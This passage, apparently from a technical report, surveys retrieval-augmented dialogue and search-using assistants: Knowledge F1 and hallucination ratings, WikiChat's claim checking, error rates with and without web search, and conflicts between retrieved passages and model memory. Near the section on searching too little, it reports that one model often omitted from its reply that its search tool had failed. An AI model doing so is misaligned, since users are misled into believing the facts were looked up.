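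Larger generators did not make better use of the passages. Shuster and colleagues tested RAG-Token with three sizes of BlenderBot, a Facebook dialogue model first trained on online discussions. On seen topics in the validation set, Knowledge F1 was 23.9 with 90 million weights, 23.2 with 400 million and 20.2 with about 3 billion. On unseen topics, it fell from 21.3 to 20.5 and then 18.7. The largest model predicted human replies on seen topics better than the 400-million-weight model, with a perplexity of 8.2 compared with 9.2, but it used less of the relevant knowledge.

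The researchers suggest that the largest model relied on its conversational fluency instead of the passages. It may also have recalled other true facts from its weights, which would lower its Knowledge F1 score. They did not have people rate these replies, so neither explanation has been tested. The trend may also be specific to BlenderBot, since T5 models with 220 million and 770 million weights scored almost the same.

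### Conversations about films

The gains were much weaker on a second dataset, CMU_DoG. Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black collected its 4,112 conversations about 30 films for *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (2018). In about half of them, both speakers had a document based on the film's Wikipedia article, and in the rest only one did. The document had four sections, one with basic information and three with scenes from the plot.

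Shuster and colleagues held out the conversations about two films for testing. On the other 28 films, RAG-Token raised Knowledge F1 from 6.6 to 8.2, while ordinary F1 fell from 15.8 to 14.8. On the two unseen films, the best system, FiD-RAG, reached a Knowledge F1 of 8.9, compared with 5.7 for BART alone. Giving the model the right section directly produced only 8.6 on the seen films, so retrieval had little room to improve the score.

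Much of this comes from the length of the gold knowledge. In *Wizard of Wikipedia* it averages 27 words, according to Dziri and colleagues, but in CMU_DoG it averages 215. If a reply has L words and all of them occur in a text of M words, precision is 1 and recall is L/M, so the highest possible score is

maximum Knowledge F1 = 100 × 2L / (L + M)

Messages in CMU_DoG average about 11 words. With M = 215, a reply of that length can score at most 9.7, however well it uses the document. The speakers' own replies averaged 5.2, less than BART scored without any passage.

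The speakers also made little use of the documents. Zhou and colleagues put 1,443 of the conversations in their lowest class because the messages shared hardly any wording with the document. In a sample of 200 replies, Dziri and colleagues found that the document fully supported 16.2% and did not support 61.4% at all. A model trained on such conversations learns that the document usually has little to do with the next message. Since Shuster and colleagues collected no human ratings for CMU_DoG, the low scores don't show whether retrieval prevented false statements about films.

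### Knowledge F1 as a substitute for human ratings

Knowledge F1 could reasonably replace raters if it tracked hallucination closely. Shuster and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between Knowledge F1 and hallucination across the nine rated systems, where −1 would mean that hallucination fell in an exact straight line as Knowledge F1 rose. The correlation for ordinary F1 was only −0.55.

The correlation is calculated from only nine systems, and one of them, BART, is far from the rest on both measures. An outlier that distant gives a high correlation almost regardless of how the other eight systems are arranged. Without BART, the published scores give a correlation between −0.72 and −0.79, depending on which of two published values one uses for FiD-RAG with five passages. With eight systems, the 95% interval around −0.72 runs from about −0.04 to −0.95. Knowledge F1 clearly separates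 a system with retrieval from one without, but it may be a poor guide to which retrieval system makes up the fewest facts.

Knowledge F1 can also fail completely on single replies. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) reports on 544 answers from four newer models, which were given a relevant passage for each answer. Knowledge F1 had a correlation of −0.10 with human judgements of whether the passage supported the answer. Precision alone, the share of the answer's words that occur in the passage, had a correlation of 0.50. These results are not exactly comparable with the 2021 ones, because the judgements concern support rather than truth and the answers are replies to questions. With only four models, correlations between whole systems were not statistically significant, so the researchers compared individual answers.

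### True replies without the wizard's sentence

The retriever seems to have found the wizard's sentence too rarely to explain such a large fall in hallucination. On unseen topics, the top five passages contained that sentence in only 33.7% of cases. If finding it always prevented a false statement and other passages had no effect, hallucination would fall from 68.2% to about 45%. Even if every successful search occurred where BART would have made something up, 34.5% of replies would still contain something false. The raters found hallucination in between 7.9% and 21.5% of replies.

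Part of the answer may be that the test of the retriever was too strict. Shuster and colleagues used the copy of Wikipedia that Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) prepared for *KILT*, a set of benchmarks that all use the same copy. For 11–12% of the *Wizard of Wikipedia* validation and test examples, Petroni and colleagues found no close match for the gold sentence in that copy, presumably because editors had since changed the articles. A passage boundary can also split a sentence. With 100-word passages, a 27-word sentence that starts at a random point has a 26% chance of being split.

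If both problems applied in full, a success rate of 33.7% would mean that the retriever found about 52% of the sentences it could have found whole. But even if it succeeded in 52% of all conversations, hallucination would only fall to about 33% on the first assumption above. Shuster and colleagues didn't measure how often either problem occurred.

The better-supported explanation is that other passages often work just as well, because a different passage from the right article usually contains a fact that supports another true reply. Petroni and colleagues trained their own RAG system on the same dataset and found that its top five passages included one from the right article in 74.6% of the unseen test examples. Human raters found correct information in 94.9% of RAG-Sequence's replies. Retrieving the wizard's sentence could explain the correct information in about 34% of replies, and BART's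 memory could explain it in another 34%. Some other passage must therefore have helped supply the correct information in at least a quarter of the replies.

Adolphs and colleagues showed that a reply can be accurate without containing the fact someone asked for. They tested a RAG-Token model, trained on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, with questions people had typed into Google. Its replies contained the answer only 13.8% of the time, compared with 46.7% for a question-answering system, although Wikipedia had the answers. Asked when the Dallas Cowboys last won a playoff game, the model replied that it wasn't sure but knew that they were the most valuable sports franchise in the world. If that claim is true, a rater would count the reply as knowledgeable and free of hallucination.

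Passages may also help by giving the generator text to copy, so that it relies less on imperfectly memorized facts, whether or not they contain the wizard's sentence. Shuster and colleagues did not test this separately, which would require giving the generator deliberately irrelevant passages and having people rate the replies.

### The cost in engagingness

Shuster and colleagues found the engagingness ratings "generally comparable", with slight drops that they attribute to some models relying too much on the retrieved text. They conclude that making models more factual does not seem to make them worse at conversation, but this is too generous to RAG-Sequence. Raters found 71.2% of its replies engaging, compared with 85.5% of BART's, a difference of 14.3 points, give or take about 11. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe RAG-Sequence as poor at retaining conversational ability.

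For most of the other systems, the loss is within the margin of error. All eight scored lower than BART, but they were compared with the same 100 BART replies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent comparisons would be. If those replies happened to be unusually engaging, every retrieval system would look worse. Doc-Only scored 85.0%, almost the same as BART, while cutting hallucination by 47 points. Retrieval therefore doesn't have to make a chat duller, although FiD-RAG, which hallucinated least, scored 78.0%.

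BART's high rating also shows that engagingness depends little on truth. Since 85.5% of its replies were engaging and 68.2% contained something false, roughly half or more must have been both engaging and partly false. The raters were also checking facts, so ordinary users, who mostly don't, would have even less reason to lose interest.

Retrieval seemed to make the conversation better in the second evaluation, where raters found 52% of BART's replies engaging and 66% of RAG-Token's. This contradicts the idea that retrieval generally makes replies less engaging. BART's rating was more than 30 points lower than in the first evaluation, although the question was the same. Judgements of engagingness evidently vary much more between groups of raters than judgements of hallucination, which differed by only 4 points for BART and 1 point for RAG-Token.

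K2R's rating was 53%, well below RAG-Token's, which fits the view that replies tied closely to one piece of knowledge are less engaging. In one conversation, someone with a new husky puppy remarked that huskies must be working dogs in the north. RAG-Token's reply was that they do race with sleds and are "an ever-changing cross-breed of the fastest dogs". K2R's reply mentioned only that they are used for sled racing, which gives the owner little to respond to.

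A direct reply is more welcome when someone has asked for a fact. Adolphs and colleagues added Google questions to the end of related *Wizard of Wikipedia* conversations and asked crowdworkers which of two replies was more engaging. In this test, K2R took its knowledge from a question-answering system. The crowdworkers chose its reply over BART's in 75.6% of comparisons and over RAG-Token's in 71.8%.

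## Retrieval in later dialogue systems and in today's assistants

The systems that Shuster and colleagues tested in 2021 searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia before every reply. Since then, developers have mostly moved to live web search, and some have added steps that check a reply before the user sees it. Current assistants usually search only when the model generates a search request.

### From a copy of Wikipedia to the live web

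A fixed copy of Wikipedia goes out of date, as the reply about Thierry Henry's job at Monaco showed, and it omits much of what people like to talk about. When Komeili and colleagues let their human wizards search the whole web, Wikipedia accounted for only about 9% of the searches.

Retrieval with Microsoft's Bing, a commercial search engine, improved BART's perplexity but barely changed its Knowledge F1, which was 6.8 without retrieval and 6.9 with it. BART could use relevant text, since it scored 23.1 on the validation conversations when the researchers gave it the gold knowledge. Bing probably returned different pages from the wizard's because it had the whole web to choose from.

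Crowdworkers tested two versions of BART, one without retrieval and one with live Bing search, by holding nearly 100 conversations with each. After every reply, they ticked the descriptions that applied to it.

| Share of replies | Without retrieval | With live search |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Factually incorrect | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| Consistent | 66.5% | 76.1% |
| Engaging | 69.9% | 81.4% |

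With about 760 replies per version, the 1.8-point fall in incorrect replies has a margin of error of about ±2.4 points, so it could be due to chance. The other three differences are too large to be explained by chance. The crowdworkers also probably missed many errors, since someone in the middle of a chat has little reason to look up a date. The raters in Shuster and colleagues' laboratory, who were checking facts, found something false in 68.2% of the replies from BART alone.

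Facebook's researchers built internet search and a long-term memory into BlenderBot 2 in 2021. *WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023) briefly reviews its successors, SeeKeR and BlenderBot 3. SeeKeR, which outperformed BlenderBot 2, used a single language model to write a search query, extract the relevant knowledge from the results and then write the reply. The last two steps are the same as K2R's. In the Elvis conversation, SeeKeR might first write "Elvis Presley most popular songs", then a sentence about "Heartbreak Hotel", then a chatty answer based on that sentence. For BlenderBot 3, the researchers fine-tuned a much larger model, with 175 billion weights, on 20 question-answering and dialogue datasets.

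Google's LaMDA, from the same period, first drafted a reply from its weights, then sent queries to a search tool and revised the draft using the results. WikiChat, a system from Stanford University, also drafts a reply first, but checks it one claim at a time.

### How WikiChat checks its own draft

Semnani and colleagues designed WikiChat to address a weakness in systems that retrieve first and then write. When the search finds nothing relevant, the generator tends to answer from parametric memory. Even when the search succeeds, the generator may add claims that aren't in the retrieved passages. The researchers cite a finding that the sources retrieved by Bing Chat, a commercial assistant based on GPT-4, supported only 58.7% of its statements.

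But they did not want to discard what the model could contribute from its weights. If a user asks whether Apple will remain a big player in technology, no single passage contains the answer, while GPT-4 can put together a sensible one from the company's finances, customers and new products. WikiChat therefore collects material from Wikipedia and from the model's memory, and checks the second kind against Wikipedia. It works in seven stages, each of which is a separate call to a language model with its own instructions and examples:

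1. The model writes a search query and notes whether the user needs recent information, information about a particular year, or neither. A retriever searches Wikipedia, re-ranks the results by date where that matters, and returns three passages.
2. The model extracts the relevant parts of these passages as bullet points and drops the rest.
3. Separately, the model writes a reply to the conversation from memory.
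4. It splits this reply into claims that make sense on their own, replacing words like "he" and "last year" with names and dates.
5. The retriever finds two passages for each claim, and the model judges whether they support it, refute it or don't contain enough information. Only supported claims survive.
6. The model drafts a new reply from the bullet points and the surviving claims.
7. It scores the draft for relevance, naturalness, repetition and correct use of dates, and then revises it.

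Suppose that in the third stage the model gives BART's old answer, that the best Elvis song is "Love Me Do". The fourth stage turns this into a claim such as "Elvis Presley recorded 'Love Me Do'". A search for that claim should find the article on the song, which lists the Beatles as the artist, so the fifth stage deletes the claim. The final reply can instead use a bullet point about "Heartbreak Hotel" from the first two stages. This kind of check works well on borrowed facts because the person or group a borrowed fact is really about usually has an article.

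If neither source yields anything, the system passes "Sorry, I'm not sure" to the last stage, which rewords it to suit the conversation.

### Results on popular, rare and recent topics

Conversations in *Wizard of Wikipedia* mostly concern well-known topics, on which GPT-4 already did well from memory. Semnani and colleagues therefore chose 20 popular, 20 rare and 20 recent Wikipedia articles. The popular ones, such as "Barack Obama" and "Gmail", had at least 16 million views each, while the rare ones, such as "Last Tycoon Stakes", had fewer than 1,000. The recent ones were among the most edited in early 2023, after the models' training data ended.

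GPT-4 played the user. It saw only the article's title and first sentence and exchanged ten messages with each chatbot. GPT-4 also split the chatbots' replies into 5,974 claims. The researchers retrieved Wikipedia passages for every claim and had three crowdworkers judge whether the passages supported it. When the crowdworkers found too little information, the researchers searched the rest of Wikipedia themselves.

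The score is the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports. The table includes Atlas, a retrieval system that then had the best results on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, and a version of WikiChat based on LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights.

| Topics | GPT-4 alone | WikiChat with GPT-4 | LLaMA alone | WikiChat with LLaMA | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 94.9% | 98.8% | 83.9% | 95.2% | 90.6% |
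| Rare | 56.0% | 94.6% | 21.2% | 87.1% | 86.5% |
| Recent | 47.5% | 98.5% | 17.7% | 90.9% | 89.4% |
| All | 66.1% | 97.3% | 40.9% | 91.1% | 88.8% |

Retrieval and checking raised GPT-4's score by only about 4 points on popular topics, because there was little to correct, but by almost 39 on rare topics and 51 on recent ones. GPT-4 alone would have done even worse on recent topics if the simulated user hadn't sometimes asked about older background.

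With GPT-4, WikiChat made 3.6 claims per reply, compared with 2.5 for GPT-4 alone and 1.4 for Atlas, so it didn't raise its accuracy score by saying less. Multiplying these counts by each system's accuracy gives about 3.5 supported claims per reply for WikiChat, 1.7 for GPT-4 and 1.2 for Atlas. About 27% of WikiChat's claims came from the model's own draft and passed the fact check. A system that only retrieves would have missed them. The check was necessary because it rejected about a third of the claims in the drafts. With LLaMA, the check rejected 54% of claims on rare topics and 64% on recent ones.

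The comparison with GPT-4 alone is somewhat unfair, because the test counts a claim as correct only if Wikipedia supports it, and WikiChat deletes any claim it can't find there. GPT-4 had no such restriction, and an article with fewer than 1,000 views may leave out a good deal that is true. So probably fewer than 44% of GPT-4's claims on rare topics were false, though the score doesn't show how many fewer. Atlas is a fairer comparison because it relied on the same copy of Wikipedia as WikiChat. Its results suggest that ordinary retrieval already brings most of the gain in accuracy, and that WikiChat's extra stages matter as much for the conversation as for accuracy. GPT-4 rated how informative the replies were, giving Atlas 2.8 out of 5 and WikiChat 4.6.

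Semnani and colleagues also had 40 people chat with either WikiChat or GPT-4 about a recent topic of their choice. Wikipedia supported 97.9% of WikiChat's claims and 42.9% of GPT-4's, but the users' ratings were much closer, at 3.8 and 3.4 out of 5. Some people who praised GPT-4 hadn't noticed several plausible but false statements it made. Six people complained that WikiChat hadn't answered them directly, and in those cases Wikipedia lacked the information.

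This checking was slow and expensive. WikiChat with GPT-4 took 26.6 seconds per reply, compared with 5.8 for GPT-4 alone. It cost 19.6 cents per claim, or about 70 cents per reply, compared with around 2 for GPT-4 alone. The searches took only 0.2 seconds, so nearly all the delay came from the language model. To reduce it, the researchers recorded the GPT-4 version's inputs and outputs in conversations about 750 other articles and fine-tuned LLaMA on them. The resulting system replied in 7.6 seconds. Because of this training, the LLaMA version's improvement over plain LLaMA isn't due to retrieval alone.

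### Current error rates with and without search

By late 2025, search had made short factual questions fairly easy. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 with thinking and web search answered 95.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. About 3% of the test's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so there is little room for improvement. On LongFact, a test of longer answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 family had an error rate of around 1% even without browsing.

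Fan and colleagues therefore built a harder test out of conversations. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up after each of the first two replies, so every conversation has three replies. The model being tested must cite a source for each factual claim.

An automated judge finds the cited sources, reads them in full and counts a claim as an error if the reference is wrong or if the source doesn't back up the details. A true statement with a bad citation is therefore an error too. In programming, the judge counts a whole reply as wrong if it uses a package or function that doesn't exist. Fan and colleagues ran two models from late 2025, which have since been replaced, with and without search:

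| Error rate | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search cut the average error rate by 29% for GPT-5.2 and by half for Claude. The rate went up in two cases, but both increases were small enough to be due to chance. The benefit was largest for research papers and medical guidelines, where the models had made the most errors from memory.

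In the questions about research papers, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share whose details the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Claude's share of claims with unsupported details fell much further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues note that Claude cited more encyclopedias while GPT-5.2 retrieved more research papers, and that the models couldn't open PDF files from their search results. A model that has seen only a paper's title and summary can cite the paper correctly and still invent its details.

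News is a simpler case, because the facts can't be in the weights. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the training of the models they tested. One asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option for "not enough information". Only a wrong choice among the four counts as an error in this table, which follows from their published accuracies and abstention rates:

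| Model | Search | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Off | 37% | 49% | 14% |
| GPT-5 mini | On | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Off | 24% | 69% | 7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | On | 83% | 16% | 1% |
| Mistral Small | Off | 39% | 43% | 18% |
| Mistral Small | On | 42% | 47% | 11% |

For the first two models, search removed most of the errors and most of the abstentions. It helped much less with Mistral Small, which seldom used it. Without search, the three models were right on roughly 70–80% of the questions they answered, although none could have been trained on the news. These are small, cheap models, and a multiple-choice question contains more clues to the answer than a chat message usually does.

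Other published error rates were measured with search, but have no comparable rate without it. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, for example, counts the incorrect claims in replies to real ChatGPT messages, and the replies with at least one major incorrect claim.

| Model, with browsing | Incorrect claims | Replies with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per reply |
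|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 without thinking | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

By these figures, GPT-5 with thinking averaged about one incorrect claim per three replies, but only about one reply in twenty had a major one, so most of the errors must have been minor or several must have occurred in the same reply. Later versions seem to make fewer errors. According to *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays press coverage of OpenAI's figures, the average hallucination rate fell from 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking to 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2, and browsing lowered GPT-5.2's rate further.

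OpenAI deliberately makes its factuality test for newer models difficult by using conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The new model replies at the same point in the conversation, and OpenAI records whether the reply contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings with little thinking. This is good evidence of progress between models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of search. OpenAI also warns that error rates on these conversations are far higher than in ordinary use. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card doesn't always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations.

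Google's FACTS benchmark has one set of factual questions for models without search and another for models with it. GPT-5 answered 55.8% of the first set and 77.7% of the second correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 30.6% and 73.2%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Because the two sets contain different questions, the gap between each model's scores reflects the questions' difficulty as well as the search tool. Both accuracy scores also count an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

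### How an assistant decides whether to search

In a current assistant, search is a tool that the model can call. The developer's software puts a description of the tool in the model's input. Instead of writing a reply, the model can generate a request in a set format, with a search query in it. The software runs the search, adds the results to the input and lets the model continue, and the model may then send more queries or reply. Whether to search is therefore a next-token prediction like any other, and depends on

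p(search request | developer's instructions, conversation so far)

Mallen and colleagues set a popularity threshold and searched only for subjects below it. In today's assistants, the threshold is implicit in the model's weights and the wording of its instructions.

How often assistants search the web varies widely. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 messages from real users to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash for 584, Grok 4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

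The researchers swapped instructions between three OpenAI models to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model. The older o4-mini searched in response to 634 of the messages when it had its own instructions and 478 when it had GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat went from 140 to only 169 when it had o4-mini's instructions. Instructions matter, but most of the difference comes from the models' training.

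These rates are for a model called through its developer's API and given only the first message of a conversation. Amani and colleagues also collected more than 170,000 conversations donated by 613 people. In those conversations, ChatGPT searched in about 6% of its turns and Claude in under 3%, although the share was growing for all four assistants.

The researchers then turned search off and resent each model the messages for which it had searched. A language model scored the replies for factuality on a scale up to 5.

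| Model | Messages it searched for | Factuality with search | Same messages, search off | Messages it didn't search for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok 4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Search improved factuality for three of the models and slightly lowered it for Claude, which had searched the most, so many of its searches must have been unnecessary or unhelpful, at least in this setup. The scores are rough, because the judge came within one point of human raters only 67–77% of the time, and each row covers different messages.

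All four models scored higher on the messages they answered without searching. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising when they don't need to search. The result fits that view, but it would also occur if the models searched on harder messages. A direct test would be to make GPT-5.3-chat search on the 860 messages it answered without searching and see whether its replies improved.

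### Searching too little

Pathirage and Srijomkwan wrote 200 questions about the latest news, which needed a search, and 200 about common knowledge, which did not, such as which international agreement regulates the arms trade. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast came close to the ideal, searching for 90–92% of the news questions and only 2 of the 200 on common knowledge.

Mistral Small searched for 39 of 191 news questions and answered 38 of those correctly, so its search tool worked. On 90 of the other 152, it chose "not enough information", although a search would probably have found the answer. A signal strong enough to make a model abstain may still not make it search. The instructions may have contributed, since they told the model to search only for current information or obscure facts. Grok 4 Fast received the same instruction and searched anyway, while GPT-5 mini never received it because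 of a mistake in the researchers' code.

Even the two good models relied partly on how a question was worded. More than half of the news questions contained a time cue, meaning a year or a word like "recent", while only one of the common-knowledge questions did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model from −1 to 1. A model gained a point for searching and answering correctly, and lost one for not searching, unless it still gave the right answer for the right reason. The two models scored 0.83–0.85 on questions with a time cue and 0.57–0.58 on questions without one. This matters in conversation because people often mention a new film or a football result without saying that it is new.

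The search tool may also be unavailable when a model needs it. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on tasks where this happened, and recorded how often the final reply didn't mention the missing tool. At the highest thinking setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A reply that doesn't mention a failed search is worse than an ordinary answer from memory, because the user may assume that the assistant looked the facts up.

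### Searching too much

Unnecessary searches waste time and money and can make a model answer when it should abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,188 questions, half of which have no definite answer. Some of those concern the future (who won the 2030 World Cup), some contain a false assumption (how many eggs tigers lay), and some are ambiguous (the capital of Georgia, the country or the US state).

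Across nine models, access to a search tool raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the share of correct abstentions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes 3 with 3 billion weights, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost 2 to 3 points on average, and one of them improved slightly. For most models, search raised accuracy much more than it reduced correct abstentions.

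A plausible cause of the harm is that articles rarely mention what nobody knows, so a search for an unanswerable question returns mostly text that seems relevant to an answer. When all the retrieved documents seemed to support an answer, the models abstained only 16–20% of the time. They abstained about 90% of the time or more when all the documents indicated that the question had no answer, but only 13–22% of the retrieved documents did so.

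To measure waste, Xie and colleagues calculated a cost for each question:

cost = tokens generated + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

They then divided the total cost by the number of correct responses, counting correct abstentions as correct. If a model writes 200 tokens, the cost is about 200 without a search, ignoring the short question, and 200 + 100 + 500 = 800 with one search that returns 400 tokens. The search is worth the extra cost if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, but it quadruples the cost of a question the model would have answered correctly without it.

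On average, search doubled the cost per correct response, from 382 to 765. Moving o4-mini from the lowest to the highest thinking setting nearly tripled its cost per correct response but raised its accuracy on answerable questions by only half a point. In tests with different search limits, most of o4-mini's accuracy gain came from the first search, and its accuracy stopped rising after about seven.

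Earlier turns also affect the decision. In tests, GPT-4o mini was less likely to abstain on a final, unanswerable question if all the earlier questions had been answerable. A conversation full of unanswerable questions made it slightly more likely to abstain.

Simple changes to the instructions increased correct abstentions by more than search had reduced them. In six of the models, adding a few examples of good abstention to the prompt raised the share of correct abstentions from 50.2% to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%.

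## What still goes wrong when the model has a passage to read

After retrieving a passage, a model still writes its reply with the weights that hold its parametric memory. It can make errors when the passage contradicts that memory, lacks the answer, or is false. Errors can also occur when the passage is about the wrong entity or when the model blends several passages.

### When memory and passage disagree

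A knowledge conflict occurs when a passage contradicts the model's parametric memory, which is the information stored in its weights. For example, Argentina won the men's football World Cup in 2022 but lost the 2026 final to Spain. A model trained before that final remembers Argentina as the champions, and it should follow a passage that reports the newer result. If the passage is a hoax, the model should rely on its memory instead, but a hoax could look much the same as an accurate passage.

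In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues formally described the problem and introduced a way to measure it. They replaced the answer in a passage with a different one and checked which of the two a model gave. Question-answering systems sometimes gave the original answer from memory, and the team proposed further training to correct this.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights. They put a false sentence before each question, such as "The capital of Poland is London" before a question about Poland's capital. A model could answer Warsaw, from memory, or London, from the text. The researchers used 47,299 combinations of countries and wrong capitals, and smaller sets for five other kinds of fact.

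| Fact | Answers from memory, average of all models | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Official language of a country | 58% | 0.43 |
| Capital of a country | 30% | 0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 22% | 0.80 |
| Author of a book | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company's headquarters | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company's founder | 7% | 0.81 |

Some of the percentages are low more because the models hadn't memorized the right answer than because they followed the text instead of it. Several of the smaller models couldn't name any author in the book set even without the false sentence. For languages and capitals, models with at least 1.4 billion weights were right at least 85% of the time without the false sentence, so it usually did conflict with what they had memorized.

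Larger models chose their memory over the passage more often, as one would expect if they store facts more strongly. Of the 31 models, 17 also did this more often when the question was about a country that people write about a lot. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such difference between countries, perhaps because its training data included enough text about all of them.

To see where in the network one answer wins, the researchers converted the model's internal vector into next-token probabilities after each layer and calculated

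Δ = log p(answer in the text) − log p(answer from memory)

If London has a probability of 0.6 and Warsaw 0.2, Δ is log 3, or about 1.1, and the model favours London, the answer in the text. In all the model families, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Both answers seem to stay available until then, which may be why small changes to the prompt can change which one the model gives.

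Some of these reversals were extreme. With the question in its usual form, Qwen3-14B never gave the capital from memory. When it had to complete "The capital of Poland is", it answered from memory 71% of the time across countries, and when the sentence began with "Of course", it did so 95% of the time. The false statement before the prompt was the same for all three wordings. People tend to write "of course" before things that everyone knows, so the phrase may make the well-known answer more likely. A percentage for how often a model follows a passage therefore applies only to the wording used in the test.

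A single false sentence also influences a model less than a typical retrieved passage would. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the false claim, all 31 models followed the text more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. Stating the false capital twice made every model in the Pythia family choose it over the true one in 85–97% of cases. A retriever that returns five wrong pages copied from one another could therefore do more harm than one that returns a single wrong page.

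These models completed raw text, without a chat format and without reasoning first. Current assistants behave differently when their instructions are clear. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in October 2026 on short texts about ordinary people who shared their names with 995 public figures. One text might describe a plumber in Winnipeg who has a film star's name. The models were instructed to label the person's occupation, age, country and gender using only the text. When the text contradicted the models' memorized facts about the public figure, none of them ever gave the memorized label.

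Instructing the model to follow the passage can almost eliminate cases where it departs from the text, which helps when the source is reliable. But a model that always follows the passage will also repeat any mistakes in it.

### Familiar names make passages easier to read

Memory can also affect how well a model reads a passage, even when the model copies no remembered fact. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing its names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept the totals adding up and the events in order, so the questions still needed the same reasoning.

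All nine models they tested did worse on the fictitious versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. Four of them show the range:

| Model | Correct, real article | Correct, fictitious article | Gap in points | Failed reasoning questions answered with the real fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 3.4 | 1.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 5.3 | 1.0% |
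| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.4 | 3.2% |

Claude's error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%, a large relative increase even though the gaps look small. The widest gap for any model and type of question was 15.7 points, for a small OLMo model on questions that needed inference other than arithmetic or working with dates.

Few of the errors can have come from the models recognising the disguised article and answering from memory, since they hardly ever gave the real fact (last column of the table). Tighidet and colleagues haven't identified the cause of the rest. An article full of invented names may also read a little less naturally, so memory need not account for the whole gap.

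Thinking didn't close the gap between real and fictitious articles. On reasoning questions, OLMo 3 Think scored 15.0 points higher than the version without thinking when the articles were real, but 12.6 points higher when they were fictitious.

The researchers also replaced only some of the details, so that the articles mixed real and invented facts. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards half, then partly recovered as the articles became wholly fictitious. A half-altered article creates a knowledge conflict, because the familiar names still prompt the model to recall facts that the article contradicts. Recent news about a well-known person is probably more like a partly altered article than a wholly fictitious one, since most of what the model remembers about the person is still right.

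Models read passages about obscure entities slightly less well than passages about famous ones. The loss is a few points, much less than a passage adds when the model can't recall the facts.

### When the passage doesn't contain the answer

A passage can be about the right person and still not contain the answer to a question about them. In 2024, Hailey Joren and colleagues introduced the term "sufficient context" for text that contains everything needed for a definite answer. They found that large models mostly answered correctly when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. They proposed using the model's confidence and an automatic judgement of whether the text is sufficient to decide when the model should abstain.

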